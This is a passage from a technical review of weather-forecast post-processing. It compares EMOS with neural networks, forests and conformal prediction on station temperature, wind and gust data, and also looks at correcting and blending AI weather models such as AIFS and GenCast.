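With nine years of training data, the best network's CRPS was 22% lower than that of global EMOS, 13% lower than that of local EMOS and 2.5% lower than that of boosted EMOS. A paper could truthfully report any of these as the gain over EMOS. The published scores have only two decimals, so the 2.5% figure could be between about 1 and 4%.

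The network had the best CRPS at 73.5% of the stations, and boosted EMOS had the best at 12.4%. The network was significantly better than boosted EMOS at 30% of the stations and significantly worse at no more than 2%. The locally fitted methods tended to do best on the coast and at sea, where the errors probably depend strongly on the site.

When temperature was the only forecast variable, a hidden layer brought no improvement, with or without the embedding, so the straight lines of EMOS are flexible enough in that case. With all predictors and the embedding, the hidden layer lowered the CRPS from 0.87 to 0.78. Boosted EMOS, though also linear, reached 0.80, probably because it has separate slopes for each station, while a network without a hidden layer can only add a constant for each station. Much of the hidden layer's benefit therefore probably came from letting the effect of the same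 cloud or humidity forecast differ between stations.

Rasp and Lerch also measured how much each predictor mattered by shuffling its values across the test cases and recording how much worse the CRPS became. After the temperature forecast itself, the altitude of the station and the height of the model's terrain mattered most, followed by variables related to sunshine, such as solar radiation and the humidity at about 1.5 km. The spread of the temperature ensemble hardly mattered. Its correlation with the forecast error was only 0.15, and on average it was about half as large as it should have been. The methods made the spread nearly right, mostly by adding a roughly constant amount.

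### Methods without a fixed distribution

The other main rivals of EMOS do not assume a normal, logistic or any other standard shape.

A quantile regression forest builds its forecast from past observations that followed similar forecasts:

1. Draw a random sample of past cases.
2. From a random subset of the predictors, find the one whose threshold best splits the sample into two groups with similar observations inside each group. One such split might be at a forecast wind speed of 8 m/s.
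3. Split each group again in the same way, until a stopping rule applies. The result is a decision tree.
4. Repeat this for many trees, each with its own random sample.
5. For a new forecast, follow the splits in every tree to a final group, and average the distributions of the past observations in these groups.

The forest needs no link function, and its forecast can take any shape that the past observations had. But it can never go beyond the highest or lowest value in the training record. This helps to explain why its CRPS in the German test was 0.95 with one year of training data, worse than plain local EMOS, but 0.81 with nine.

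A Bernstein quantile network produces the quantile function directly, that is, the value that the weather stays below with probability $\tau$:

$$Q(\tau)=\sum_{l=0}^{d}\alpha_l\binom{d}{l}\tau^l(1-\tau)^{d-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha_0\le\alpha_1\le\dots\le\alpha_d.$$

With $d=1$, the quantile function is a straight line from $\alpha_0$ to $\alpha_1$, so all values between them are equally likely. Higher degrees allow more complicated shapes. Schulz and Lerch used $d=12$, so the network has 13 outputs, the first coefficient and the 12 steps between neighbouring coefficients. A final function makes them all positive, so the quantiles always increase with $\tau$ and the forecast never includes negative wind. The CRPS has no convenient formula for this distribution, so training minimises the quantile loss at 99 levels from 1 to 99%. Averaged over all levels, this loss is proportional to the CRPS. The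 quantile loss is $\tau$ times the distance between the observation and the forecast quantile if the observation is above the quantile, and $1-\tau$ times the distance if it is below. For the 90% quantile, an observation 1 m/s above it adds nine times as much loss as one 1 m/s below it.

A histogram network treats forecasting as classification by dividing the possible values into bins and predicting a probability for each. All values within a bin are equally likely, so if an observation falls in a bin of width $h$ with probability $p$, the logarithmic score is $\ln h-\ln p$. The bins are fixed in advance, so training can lower the score only by raising $p$. Schulz and Lerch got physically inconsistent forecasts with equal bins of 0.5 m/s, so they started with one bin for each observed value and merged bins until 20 remained. They trained ten networks and averaged the quantile functions, because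 averaging the bin probabilities makes forecasts too wide.

Isotonic distributional regression assumes only that higher forecasts go with higher distributions of outcomes. Suppose four past forecasts were 4, 6, 8 and 10 m/s, and the wind exceeded 7 m/s after the second and fourth. Taken separately, the cases give probabilities of 0, 1, 0 and 1 for exceeding 7 m/s, which contradicts the assumption because the probability falls from the second case to the third. The method averages those two cases and gets 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. It does the same for every threshold. Because every threshold uses the same order of cases, the probability of exceeding a higher threshold is never greater than the probability of exceeding a lower one. When the input is a whole ensemble, some pairs of forecasts have no clear order, and the method places no constraint on them.

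### Eight methods for wind gusts

Schulz and Lerch compared all these methods on hourly wind gusts at the 175 German stations. The forecasts, up to 21 hours ahead, came from the German weather service's 20-member ensemble, which has a 2.8 km grid. They trained all methods on data from late 2010 to 2015 and tested them on 2016. EMOS, boosted EMOS and the distributional regression network used a logistic distribution truncated at zero. Boosted EMOS, the forest and the three networks could use sixty other forecast variables.

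They also included member-by-member post-processing, which shifts and rescales the original members. In the table, the intervals should contain 90.5% of the observations:

| Method | CRPS (m/s) | Interval width (m/s) | Coverage | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.33 | 2.85 | 47.9% | – |
| *Gust forecasts only* | | | | |
| EMOS | 0.95 | 5.94 | 92.5% | 19 min |
| Member-by-member | 0.97 | 6.10 | 90.8% | 51,242 min |
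| Isotonic distributional regression | 0.98 | 4.72 | 84.0% | 8,100 min |
| *With other predictors* | | | | |
| Boosted EMOS | 0.88 | 5.24 | 91.0% | 510 min |
| Quantile regression forest | 0.87 | 5.41 | 91.4% | 282 min |
| Distributional regression network | 0.84 | 5.05 | 91.5% | 399 min |
| Bernstein quantile network | 0.84 | 4.94 | 90.4% | 387 min |
| Histogram network | 0.86 | 5.07 | 90.2% | 321 min |

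EMOS was the best of the three methods that used only gust forecasts, improving on the raw ensemble by 29%. The distributional regression network had a CRPS 12% lower than EMOS and 4.5% lower than boosted EMOS. Its intervals were 15% narrower than those of EMOS, with nearly the same coverage.

Schulz and Lerch tested each combination of station and lead time separately. The distributional regression network was significantly better than boosted EMOS in 84% of the combinations and significantly worse in 3%. One of the networks was best at 162 of the 175 stations. The forest or boosted EMOS was best at the other 13, most of which are in the mountains or on the coast.

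The extra predictors include information about sunset. When the ground cools in the evening, turbulence dies down and the wind near the surface becomes calmer, sometimes abruptly. The raw ensemble forecasts this change poorly, and its bias grows about 18 hours into the forecast. Solar radiation was among the important predictors for the forest and the networks, especially around that time. EMOS had separate coefficients for each hour and month, so it also corrected the average bias, but it could not account for differences between evenings in the same month.

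For gusts above 25 m/s, the raw ensemble was no better than climatology, while all eight methods kept some skill at every threshold. Above 30 m/s, boosted EMOS and the forest lost more skill than the other methods.

### A shared benchmark for Europe

Results from different studies are hard to compare because each uses its own stations, years and predictors. European weather services therefore built a common data set, EUPPBench, which Demaeyer, Bhend and colleagues (2023) describe in *The EUPPBench postprocessing benchmark dataset v1.0*. It pairs ECMWF forecasts up to five days ahead with observations at 234 stations in western and central Europe. The training data are 11-member reforecasts covering 20 years, and the test data are the 51-member forecasts of 2017 and 2018, when ECMWF did not change the resolution of its model.

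The eight methods in the first benchmark post-processed temperature forecasts, using only the temperature forecast itself and fixed inputs such as station altitude, lead time and day of the year. EMOS was fitted separately for each station and lead time, with smooth seasonal terms. All methods improved on the raw ensemble, by up to 50% at the start of the forecast and by 10 to 40% on the fifth day, and most scored about the same.

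The exception was ANET, a neural network that processes the members one by one and covers all stations and lead times with a single model. It had the lowest CRPS, and its lead was largest at stations above 1,000 m. In significance tests, ANET, EMOS, AR-EMOS and one other statistical method outperformed the rest, including the distributional regression network. AR-EMOS first corrects each member for the tendency of its recent errors to persist. Demaeyer and colleagues had expected the distributional regression network to gain little, since most of its advantage in earlier studies came from additional predictors.

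ANET shows that a network can beat a well-fitted EMOS even without other weather variables, but the reason is not clear from the benchmark. Training on all stations and lead times together is a more likely explanation than treating ensemble members separately, because an earlier comparison of two temperature networks found no benefit from separate treatment.

### Stations without observations

In her 2026 comparison, Lakatos used the same kind of German data as Rasp and Lerch, with forecasts 48 hours ahead and 2016 as the test year. She trained on about 70% of the stations and held out the rest, 30 for temperature and 53 for wind speed. The networks were a distributional regression network, a graph neural network, which links stations less than 50 km apart, and a transformer, which calculates how much each station should contribute to the forecast at every other one. Each method had a version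 with only the mean and standard deviation of the target variable's ensemble and a version with more than 40 predictors. For EMOS, the second version was boosted. The table shows the CRPS, in °C for temperature and m/s for wind:

| Stations and predictors | Raw | Global EMOS | Clustered EMOS | Local EMOS | Distributional network | Transformer | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, observed, few | 1.141 | 0.992 | 0.973 | 0.858 | 1.006 | 1.002 | 0.962 |
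| Temperature, observed, many | 1.141 | 0.894 | 0.866 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.760 | 0.769 |
| Temperature, held out, few | 1.102 | 0.971 | 0.998 | 1.040 | 0.996 | 0.989 | 1.015 |
| Temperature, held out, many | 1.102 | 0.889 | 0.919 | 1.066 | 0.874 | 0.869 | 0.945 |
| Wind, observed, few | 0.986 | 0.865 | 0.828 | 0.625 | 0.855 | 0.867 | 0.810 |
| Wind, observed, many | 0.986 | 0.806 | 0.768 | 0.595 | 0.604 | 0.574 | 0.672 |
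| Wind, held out, few | 0.966 | 0.841 | 0.835 | 1.074 | 0.841 | 0.856 | 0.843 |
| Wind, held out, many | 0.966 | 0.769 | 0.768 | 1.204 | 0.827 | 0.840 | 0.786 |

With few predictors, the networks were at a disadvantage against local EMOS at the observed stations because their inputs did not identify the station. They are more comparable to global EMOS, and the distributional regression network scored within 1.5% of it for both variables. This agrees with the German test of 2018, in which adding a hidden layer without further predictors did not help.

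With many predictors, the transformer performed best at the observed stations, 3% ahead of boosted local EMOS for temperature and 3.5% ahead for wind. The simpler distributional regression network was slightly behind boosted EMOS for both variables.

At the held-out stations, the transformer was 2% better than boosted global EMOS for temperature, but clustered and global boosted EMOS beat all three networks for wind. The distributional regression network was 7% worse than those two EMOS versions. Local EMOS with borrowed coefficients was worse than the raw ensemble for wind, and adding predictors made it worse still, presumably because more coefficients were tuned to a different location.

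The networks were also overconfident at the held-out temperature stations, where intervals that should have contained 96.1% of the observations contained 92.1% for the transformer and 88.8% for the graph network. The intervals from boosted clustered EMOS contained 96.3%, but they were about a third wider than the transformer's. The graph network did badly on the Feldberg, a summit in the Black Forest, because its links account for distance but not altitude.

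Lakatos also took a weighted average of the temperature distributions from boosted local EMOS and the transformer. Its CRPS at the observed stations was 0.734, 3% better than the transformer alone, so the two methods must make partly different errors. At the held-out stations, using the same weights at every station did not help. Using separate weights for stations at low, medium and high elevations lowered the transformer's CRPS from 0.869 to 0.861, but made the distributional regression network slightly worse.

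The held-out results come from a single split of one country's stations, so a different split could change the ranking of methods whose scores differ by only a few per cent.

### Where the gains come from

A machine-learning method can differ from EMOS in using more predictors, in allowing nonlinear relationships and in leaving the shape of the distribution open. The studies by Rasp and Lerch, Schulz and Lerch, and Lakatos allow a rough separation. Each row starts with local EMOS, then adds predictors by boosting, then replaces boosted EMOS with the best network that has the same distribution family:

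| Study | Local EMOS | Boosted local EMOS | Best network, same family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasp and Lerch, temperature | 0.90 | 0.80 (−11%) | 0.78 (−2.5%) |
| Schulz and Lerch, gusts | 0.95 | 0.88 (−7%) | 0.84 (−4.5%) |
| Lakatos, temperature | 0.858 | 0.782 (−9%) | 0.760 (−3%) |
| Lakatos, wind speed | 0.625 | 0.595 (−5%) | 0.574 (−3.5%) |

In all four cases, adding predictors to EMOS helped more than then replacing it with a neural network. The figures in the last column are slightly optimistic because they come from the network that did best on the test data.

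Nonlinearity can't explain all of the last step either, because the networks also learn from all stations at once, whereas boosted EMOS sees only one. Quantile regression forests offer a partial check, since they are nonlinear and don't assume a fixed distribution shape, but also train on one station at a time. They performed about as well as boosted EMOS, at 0.81 against 0.80 for temperature and 0.87 against 0.88 for gusts. This suggests that the networks owe part of their lead to the larger training set.

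Whether a more flexible distribution helps depends on the variable. For gusts, the Bernstein network and the distributional regression network had the same CRPS, with one significantly better in 43% of the combinations of station and lead time and the other in 47%. The histogram network was slightly worse than both. For temperature, a network that forecast probabilities for bins was only about as good as the raw ensemble in Rasp and Lerch's first experiments. They concluded that a standard distribution is an advantage where it fits well. It does not have this advantage for solar power, because the errors are lopsided.

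### What a fair comparison needs

The most important condition for a fair comparison is that EMOS gets the same information as the machine-learning model. If a neural network uses forty predictors and EMOS uses two, the result mainly shows that the extra predictors are useful. Boosted EMOS is the right baseline in that case. If the network's inputs identify the station, EMOS should have coefficients fitted to each station, or at least to clusters of similar stations.

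The comparison also depends on the training data. In the German temperature test, plain local EMOS did no better with nine years of data than with one, because one year is enough to estimate its four coefficients. With the longer record, boosted EMOS improved by 6%, the best network by 5% and the forest by 15%, so a comparison on a short record favours plain EMOS. Rasp and Lerch also reduced the CRPS of local EMOS from 0.90 to 0.88 by training it only on days from the same time of year, a gain almost as large as the network's lead over boosted EMOS.

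The distribution used in EMOS has to suit the variable. Lakatos (2025), in *A Composite-Loss Graph Neural Network for the Multivariate Post-Processing*, compared EMOS with neural networks for solar radiation at 18 stations in northern Chile. For daylight cases, the CRPS was 52% of the raw ensemble's for EMOS and 41% for the best network, so the network was about a fifth better. This gain is much larger than in the German studies, but it has several possible causes. EMOS used a normal distribution censored at zero, which has no upper limit. It shared its coefficients within three groups of stations, while the network also received each station's position and altitude and the lead time. The score also covered only cases in which the observed radiation was at least 7.5 W/m², and selecting cases by their outcome can distort a ranking. For visibility, the same study compared the network with ordered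 logistic regression, which had local coefficients and nearly the same predictors, and the network was only 3% better.

Researchers should also put similar effort into the networks and EMOS. On the EUPPBench temperature data, Baran and Mihalina trained five networks that differed in size, inputs and training data. One of the weaker versions, trained on a 40-day rolling window, had a CRPS of 1.009 °C without their penalty for wide intervals. Across all five, the CRPS without the penalty ranged from 0.949 to 1.020 °C, a difference of 7%. This is larger than a network's typical lead over boosted EMOS. If somebody tries many networks and one standard EMOS, part of the reported gain comes from the extra trials. Baran and Mihalina's study has no EMOS forecasts, so it can't show whether any of the five would have beaten EMOS.

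In the EUPPBench comparison, Demaeyer and colleagues replaced every missing corrected forecast with the raw one so that a method could not improve its average score by leaving out difficult cases.

### Joint forecasts for several places

Most alternatives to EMOS also correct each place separately and need a further step, such as ensemble copula coupling, to produce joint forecasts. Suppose three members forecast 2, 5 and 3 °C in one valley and 1, 4 and 0 °C in the next, and three evenly spaced quantiles of the EMOS forecasts are 0, 2 and 4 °C for the first valley and −2, 1 and 3 °C for the second. Copula coupling assigns these values in the order of the original members. The first member was the coldest in the first valley and the middle one in the second, so it gets 0 and 1 °C. The second member gets 4 and 3 °C, and the third gets 2 and −2 °C. Each valley keeps its corrected distribution.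 The procedure needs no fitting, which makes EMOS with copula coupling a common baseline for joint forecasts, but any mistake in the ensemble's ordering carries over. The Schaake shuffle takes the order from past observations instead. In the Chilean study, Lakatos scored the joint forecasts with the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several places. Copula coupling improved EMOS, but a graph neural network that produced all stations' values together was better. A simpler network that treated the stations as independent also beat EMOS with copula coupling, so much of the difference came from better forecasts at the single stations. Reordering the simpler network's values to match the graph network's forecasts worked better than using the order of the raw ensemble, which suggests that the raw ensemble's ordering was part of the problem.

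## EMOS applied to AI weather models

Neural networks can also replace the weather model itself, and EMOS can correct their forecasts the same way it corrects those of a physics-based ensemble.

An AI weather model learns how the atmosphere changes over a few hours, usually from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. To make a forecast, the model takes the two latest states of the atmosphere on a global grid and calculates the next one, which becomes input for the following step. One 15-day forecast from ECMWF's AI model takes about four minutes on a single graphics processor, but the model still depends on physics-based forecasting for its training data and starting conditions.

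The first successful AI models gave single forecasts and were trained to minimise squared error. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all possible outcomes, so their maps became smoother at longer lead times. Newer models use random numbers to produce ensembles. AIFS (Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System), which ECMWF has run operationally as an ensemble since July 2025, feeds random numbers into its network at every six-hour step. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, starts each 12-hour step from random noise and gradually turns it into a possible weather map. NeuralGCM, from Google, combines a conventional solver for the large-scale flow with a neural network for processes too small for the grid.

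### Training on the CRPS

ECMWF trains its AI ensemble by running two or four members from the same starting state, scoring them with the CRPS, and adjusting the network's 229 million coefficients to lower the average score (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024, *AIFS-CRPS*). EMOS fits its four coefficients on the same principle, by minimizing the CRPS.

The ordinary CRPS favours ensembles that are too narrow when there are few members. The "fair" CRPS removes this effect. For two members $x_1$ and $x_2$ and an observation $y$, it is

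$$\tfrac12\big(|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|\big)-\tfrac12|x_1-x_2|,$$

whereas the ordinary CRPS subtracts only a quarter of the distance between the members. The fair version has a flaw of its own. If $x_1$ happens to equal $y$, the score is zero wherever $x_2$ lies. ECMWF therefore trains on a mixture of 95% fair and 5% ordinary CRPS.

Because the CRPS is a proper score, a perfectly trained model would give the right distribution for whatever it learned to forecast. But AIFS learned to forecast an analysis, which is an estimate of the atmosphere's state on a grid with cells about 30 km wide, and most users want the weather at a particular place. Suppose the forecast for the cell is perfect, with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the temperature at a station differs from the cell's value by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C. The error at the station then has a standard deviation of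 1.8 °C, and the model's 90% interval contains only 64% of the station's observations.

AI ensembles can have other faults even on the grid. AIFS trains on forecasts of up to 72 hours but runs for 15 days. Its starting conditions include disturbances that ECMWF designed to make the physics-based ensemble wide enough. The AI ensemble's forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, about 5.5 km up, are too spread out in the first days, and Lang and colleagues suspect that these disturbances are the cause. Smaller disturbances gave better results in their first tests.

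### Wind speed at 9,246 stations

Kocsis and Baran tested whether EMOS helps AIFS as much as it helps ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They used 50-member forecasts of wind speed 10 metres above the ground, issued between July and November 2025 for 1 to 15 days ahead. They fitted a truncated normal EMOS separately for each of 9,246 stations, training on the previous 60 days because a 30-day window had given unstable fits beyond day 10. Very strong winds in the training data still sometimes produced a very negative location and a very large scale, so they penalised coefficients that became too large.

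They also fitted quantile regression for 50 percentiles of the wind speed, with the ensemble's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles as predictors. It has many more coefficients than EMOS, so they fitted it to 100 clusters of stations instead of single stations. The test covered 13 September to 30 November. The table compares AIFS with the physics-based ensemble after the same correction:

| Forecasts compared | AIFS CRPS, day 1 | AIFS CRPS, day 10 | Stations with a significant difference, day 1 | Stations with a significant difference, day 10 |
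|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 4.6% worse | 3.7% worse | 64.1% | 52.6% |
| EMOS | 2.7% worse | 0.1% better | 25.0% | 16.0% |
| Quantile regression | 2.8% worse | equal | 26.2% | 19.2% |

After EMOS, the physics-based ensemble was significantly better than AIFS only up to day 4 and on day 15. From day 5 to day 12, AIFS was very slightly but not significantly ahead. EMOS removed the whole gap between them on day 10 but less than half of it on day 1.

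The coarser grid of AIFS, with cells of about 30 km against 9 km, could explain much of the raw difference. A local EMOS fit can remove a constant error from smoothed terrain, but it can't restore a local wind pattern that changes from day to day. The station results also suggest local errors, since on day 1 raw AIFS was significantly better at 29% of the stations and significantly worse at 35%.

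Both raw ensembles were worse than a climatological forecast made from the latest 50 observations at each station. After either correction, both beat climatology significantly up to day 11. At these stations, correcting the forecasts mattered much more than the choice between the two weather models.

EMOS had a better CRPS than quantile regression up to day 7, but the difference was significant only on the first three days for the physics-based ensemble and the first four for AIFS. Kocsis and Baran suggest that local fitting gave EMOS this advantage. Quantile regression had flatter rank histograms at every lead time they examined. It also forecast the 5th percentile better at all lead times. After day 7 it forecast the 95th percentile better too, possibly because the truncated normal distribution used in EMOS has a thin upper tail.

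These results differ from ECMWF's evaluation for February to September 2024, in which raw AIFS had a better CRPS for wind than the raw physics-based ensemble in the tropics and northern extratropics. In every region of the 2025 data, the raw physics-based ensemble was significantly better than raw AIFS at more stations than it was significantly worse. The two evaluations cover different periods and stations, but nobody has shown which difference explains the disagreement. After EMOS, AIFS did lead in the tropics, where on day 10 it was significantly better at 14% of the 799 stations and significantly worse at 5%.

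The 2025 test covers a single autumn, and ECMWF upgraded both systems in May 2026, so the ranking may have changed since.

### What a ranking before and after correction shows

EMOS removes simple differences between models. Suppose one ensemble is a copy of another with each member $x$ changed to $2+0.9x$. Their raw scores will usually differ, but EMOS fitted separately to each issues the same distribution for both, because the intercept, slope and variance coefficient adjust to cancel the change. A raw ranking therefore reflects both errors that can be corrected using past forecasts and differences in how well the models follow the weather from day to day. A ranking after EMOS mostly reflects how well they follow the weather.

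Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, point out that many studies compare AI models with raw physics-based forecasts, although weather services correct those before publishing them. They propose the potential CRPS, a measure for single-valued forecasts. To calculate it, they apply isotonic distributional regression to each model's forecasts and compute the CRPS of the resulting distributions.

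The regression depends only on the order of the forecasts, so distorting them without changing their order leaves the potential CRPS unchanged. In a simulation, one forecaster issued the mean of the correct distribution, another its median and a third its 90th percentile. Their root-mean-square errors were 7.58, 7.75 and 12.46, but all three had a potential CRPS of 3.52 because they had the same information.

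The regression uses the test data, which makes the measure slightly optimistic. Even so, the potential CRPS of ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast was very close to the actual CRPS of its ensemble. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind AI model that gives a single forecast, scored better on this measure than the physics-based high-resolution forecast.

Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for African rainfall in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*. They used isotonic regression to recalibrate GraphCast, GenCast, the network behind WeatherNext 2 and ECMWF's ensemble, and tested each fit on data it had not used. The AI models had a median advantage of about 5% over ECMWF across three rainfall data sets. They were better in wet regions, while ECMWF was better in dry, high areas, where its finer grid resolves the mountains. After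 recalibration, GraphCast's single forecast was about as good overall as the WeatherNext 2 network's ensemble, which was still significantly better at longer lead times. Calibration therefore explains some of the apparent difference between a single forecast and an ensemble.

Weather models may rank differently after neural post-processing than after EMOS, because neural post-processors also use variables other than the one being corrected. The 2024 version of AIFS did not forecast cloud cover or solar radiation, so the physics-based model could score better than AIFS after a correction that uses them, even where the two score the same after EMOS.

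### Scoring against analyses or stations

Some studies correct only the physics-based ensemble. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared ECMWF's raw and EMOS-corrected ensembles with raw GenCast and WeatherNext 2. They used temperature forecasts over land in 2022 and scored them against ECMWF's operational analysis. A record is a temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for the same place, month and hour, and a record ratio above 1 again means that the forecasts implied too many records. The results for three days ahead are:

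| Forecast | CRPS, gain over raw ECMWF | Brier score for records, gain over raw ECMWF | Record ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ECMWF ensemble | – | – | 0.68 |
| ECMWF ensemble with EMOS | 14% | 14% | 1.39 |
| GenCast, raw | 17% | 21% | about 1.05 |
| WeatherNext 2, raw | 25% | 24% | 1.03 |

EMOS brought the physics-based ensemble close to GenCast on the ordinary CRPS, but both AI models forecast records better. EMOS gave records too much probability, as it did in the heat-record study. This may be partly because Wessel and colleagues fitted the coefficients to 2018 and 2019 forecasts from an older, probably less accurate version of the model, and estimated the variance from squared errors, which outliers affect strongly.

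Scoring the same forecasts against ERA5 changed the ranking. EMOS fitted to the operational analysis was only about as good as the raw ensemble, while EMOS fitted to ERA5 beat both AI models on the CRPS. The AI models, whose last training stage had used the operational analysis, became strongly underdispersed. An earlier GenCast trained only on ERA5 scored worst against the operational analysis but well against ERA5.

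Correction and training both fit a forecast to the dataset used as truth. ERA5 has a grid spacing of about 31 km and the operational analysis about 9 km, so they differ most over mountains. In 2022 the operational analysis contained 795,818 record-breaking cases and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 cases were in both. A model can therefore score better than a competitor by learning the peculiarities of one dataset, without predicting the actual weather any better.

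Station observations are a more neutral test, although both analyses also use them. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 had a 10% better Brier score than the raw ECMWF ensemble for records three days ahead, and GenCast had a 7% better score than ECMWF. Both gains were less than half of those measured against the operational analysis. About half of the station records lay above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF. Against the operational analysis, only 9 to 21% of records lay above every member of the AI ensembles. An ensemble that is almost perfectly calibrated on a grid can therefore still need correction at a station.

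### Blending AI and physics-based forecasts

Weather services can also combine the two kinds of model. Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, tested this at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology with the single-forecast version of AIFS. Without changing any settings, they ran it through the bureau's IMPROVER system, which already corrected ECMWF's forecasts. Instead of EMOS, the system here subtracts the average error of the last 30 days at each grid point, turns the forecast into probabilities of exceeding many thresholds, and adjusts those probabilities to match past frequencies.

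The test covered temperature, dew point and wind at 569 stations over about 16 weeks in 2024. Correction improved AIFS about as much as it improved the physics-based forecasts, and in some cases the gain was equivalent to more than a day of lead time. Adding AIFS to a blend of ECMWF's ensemble and high-resolution forecast significantly improved both the squared error and the CRPS, even where AIFS was the less accurate model.

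A less accurate model can improve a blend because its errors differ. If a blend gives weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, which add up to one, to two forecasts with distribution functions $F_1$ and $F_2$, its score is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}_{\text{blend}}=w_1\,\mathrm{CRPS}_1+w_2\,\mathrm{CRPS}_2-w_1w_2\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F_1(z)-F_2(z)\big)^2dz.$$

The last term, called diversity, is larger the more the forecasts differ. Suppose the better model has a CRPS of 1.00 °C and the other 1.10 °C, with weights of 80% and 20%. The blend beats the better model if the integral exceeds 0.125 °C. Two normal forecasts with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C and means 1 °C apart give 0.18 °C, which is enough.

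Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, used this formula to study temperature forecasts for UK stations from November 2024 to January 2025. They combined the AIFS ensemble with the Met Office's regional ensemble, which has a grid of about 2 km, and gave 80% of the weight to whichever was better at each lead time. The regional ensemble was better for the first four forecast days and AIFS for the fifth. The blend beat both on all five days.

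Two days ahead, diversity was about 12% of the blend's CRPS. It was about 11% when ECMWF's physics-based ensemble replaced AIFS, and the two blends scored almost the same. A blend of AIFS and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble had less diversity, about 9%, and did worse at almost all lead times. AIFS learned from data that ECMWF's physics-based system produced, which may explain why their errors are alike. The benefit in this test came from adding an independent model, whether or not it used AI.

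The study also applied EMOS before and after blending, this time with AIFS and the Met Office's global ensemble at equal weights. EMOS improved both ensembles by similar amounts, and blending the corrected forecasts gave better results than blending the raw ones. Applying EMOS again to the blend improved the scores further, mostly at short lead times.

The second correction helps because a blend of calibrated forecasts is usually too wide. If two forecasts have means of 9 and 11 °C and standard deviations of 1.5 °C, their equally weighted blend has a standard deviation of 1.8 °C, because the disagreement between the models adds to the uncertainty that each already includes. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues fitted EMOS to October alone, about 31 cases per station, and used the coefficients through the winter. A longer record might show a larger gain.

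### Conformal prediction

EMOS gives no guarantee that its intervals will contain the stated share of observations. Asch and colleagues, in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, tested a method that does. Online conformal prediction adjusts an interval after every forecast, depending on whether the interval contained the observation. For a 90% interval it works as follows:

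1. Take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the ensemble.
2. Subtract a padding $c$ from the lower one and add it to the upper one. A negative $c$ narrows the interval.
3. When the observation arrives, check whether it fell inside.
4. After a miss, increase $c$ by $0.9\eta$. After a hit, decrease it by $0.1\eta$.

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the padding changes. With $\eta=0.5$ °C, a miss moves both ends of the interval outwards by 0.45 °C and a hit moves them inwards by 0.05 °C. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the padding stays level only if the interval misses 10% of the time.

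The guarantee follows from adding up the steps. After $T$ forecasts, the padding has changed by $\eta$ times the number of misses in excess of $0.1T$, so

$$\text{share of misses}=0.1+\frac{c_{\text{end}}-c_{\text{start}}}{\eta T}.$$

The padding $c$ stays bounded. It falls once the interval covers every possible temperature, because no observation can then fall outside it, and it rises once the interval is empty, because every observation then does. The last term therefore shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, whatever the distribution of the weather and however poor the ensemble.

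The guaranteed bound is loose. For forecasts five days ahead, a possible temperature range of 60 °C and $\eta=0.5$ °C, it allows the share of misses to be 12.5 percentage points off target after 1,000 forecasts. Asch and colleagues report much faster convergence in practice, with coverage coming within one percentage point of the target in days. Their version adjusts the percentile levels instead of the temperature, so one step size suits every climate.

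One study applied conformal prediction and EMOS to temperature and rain forecasts from GenCast, NeuralGCM and AIFS for 2022 to 2024, scoring most of them against ERA5. The raw intervals were mostly too narrow, even though these models are trained to produce probabilities. Conformal prediction brought the average coverage almost exactly to the target at every level and for lead times from 1 to 15 days. EMOS generally improved coverage too, but by less.

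The EMOS baseline was weak, as the study partly acknowledges. It was fitted to only the previous 30 days at each grid point, with neighbouring points added for rain. NeuralGCM ran only every three days and AIFS twice a week, so each temperature fit may have had about ten cases to estimate four coefficients. A longer record would probably have given EMOS better coverage.

Conformal prediction left the CRPS almost unchanged, because it adds the same padding at both ends without shifting the forecast. If a model is always 2 °C too warm, EMOS shifts the distribution down, while the conformal method leaves it 2 °C too warm and widens it until the coverage is right. The two methods could be combined, with EMOS supplying the percentiles and the conformal adjustment correcting their coverage, but the study did not test this.

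The guarantee applies to the average over all days, so coverage can still be poor on extreme days. For example, a 90% interval that contains the observation on 874 of 950 ordinary days and 26 of 50 extreme days has exactly 90% coverage overall but only 52% on the extreme days. In the study, coverage was worse on days above the 95th percentile of the local climate than on all days. The conformal adjustment improved it for temperature but only marginally for rain.

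Part of that shortfall is unavoidable because the test selects days by their outcome, as in the forecaster's dilemma. For example, the 90% interval of a calibrated climatological forecast ends at the 95th percentile of the climate, so it misses every observation above that percentile.
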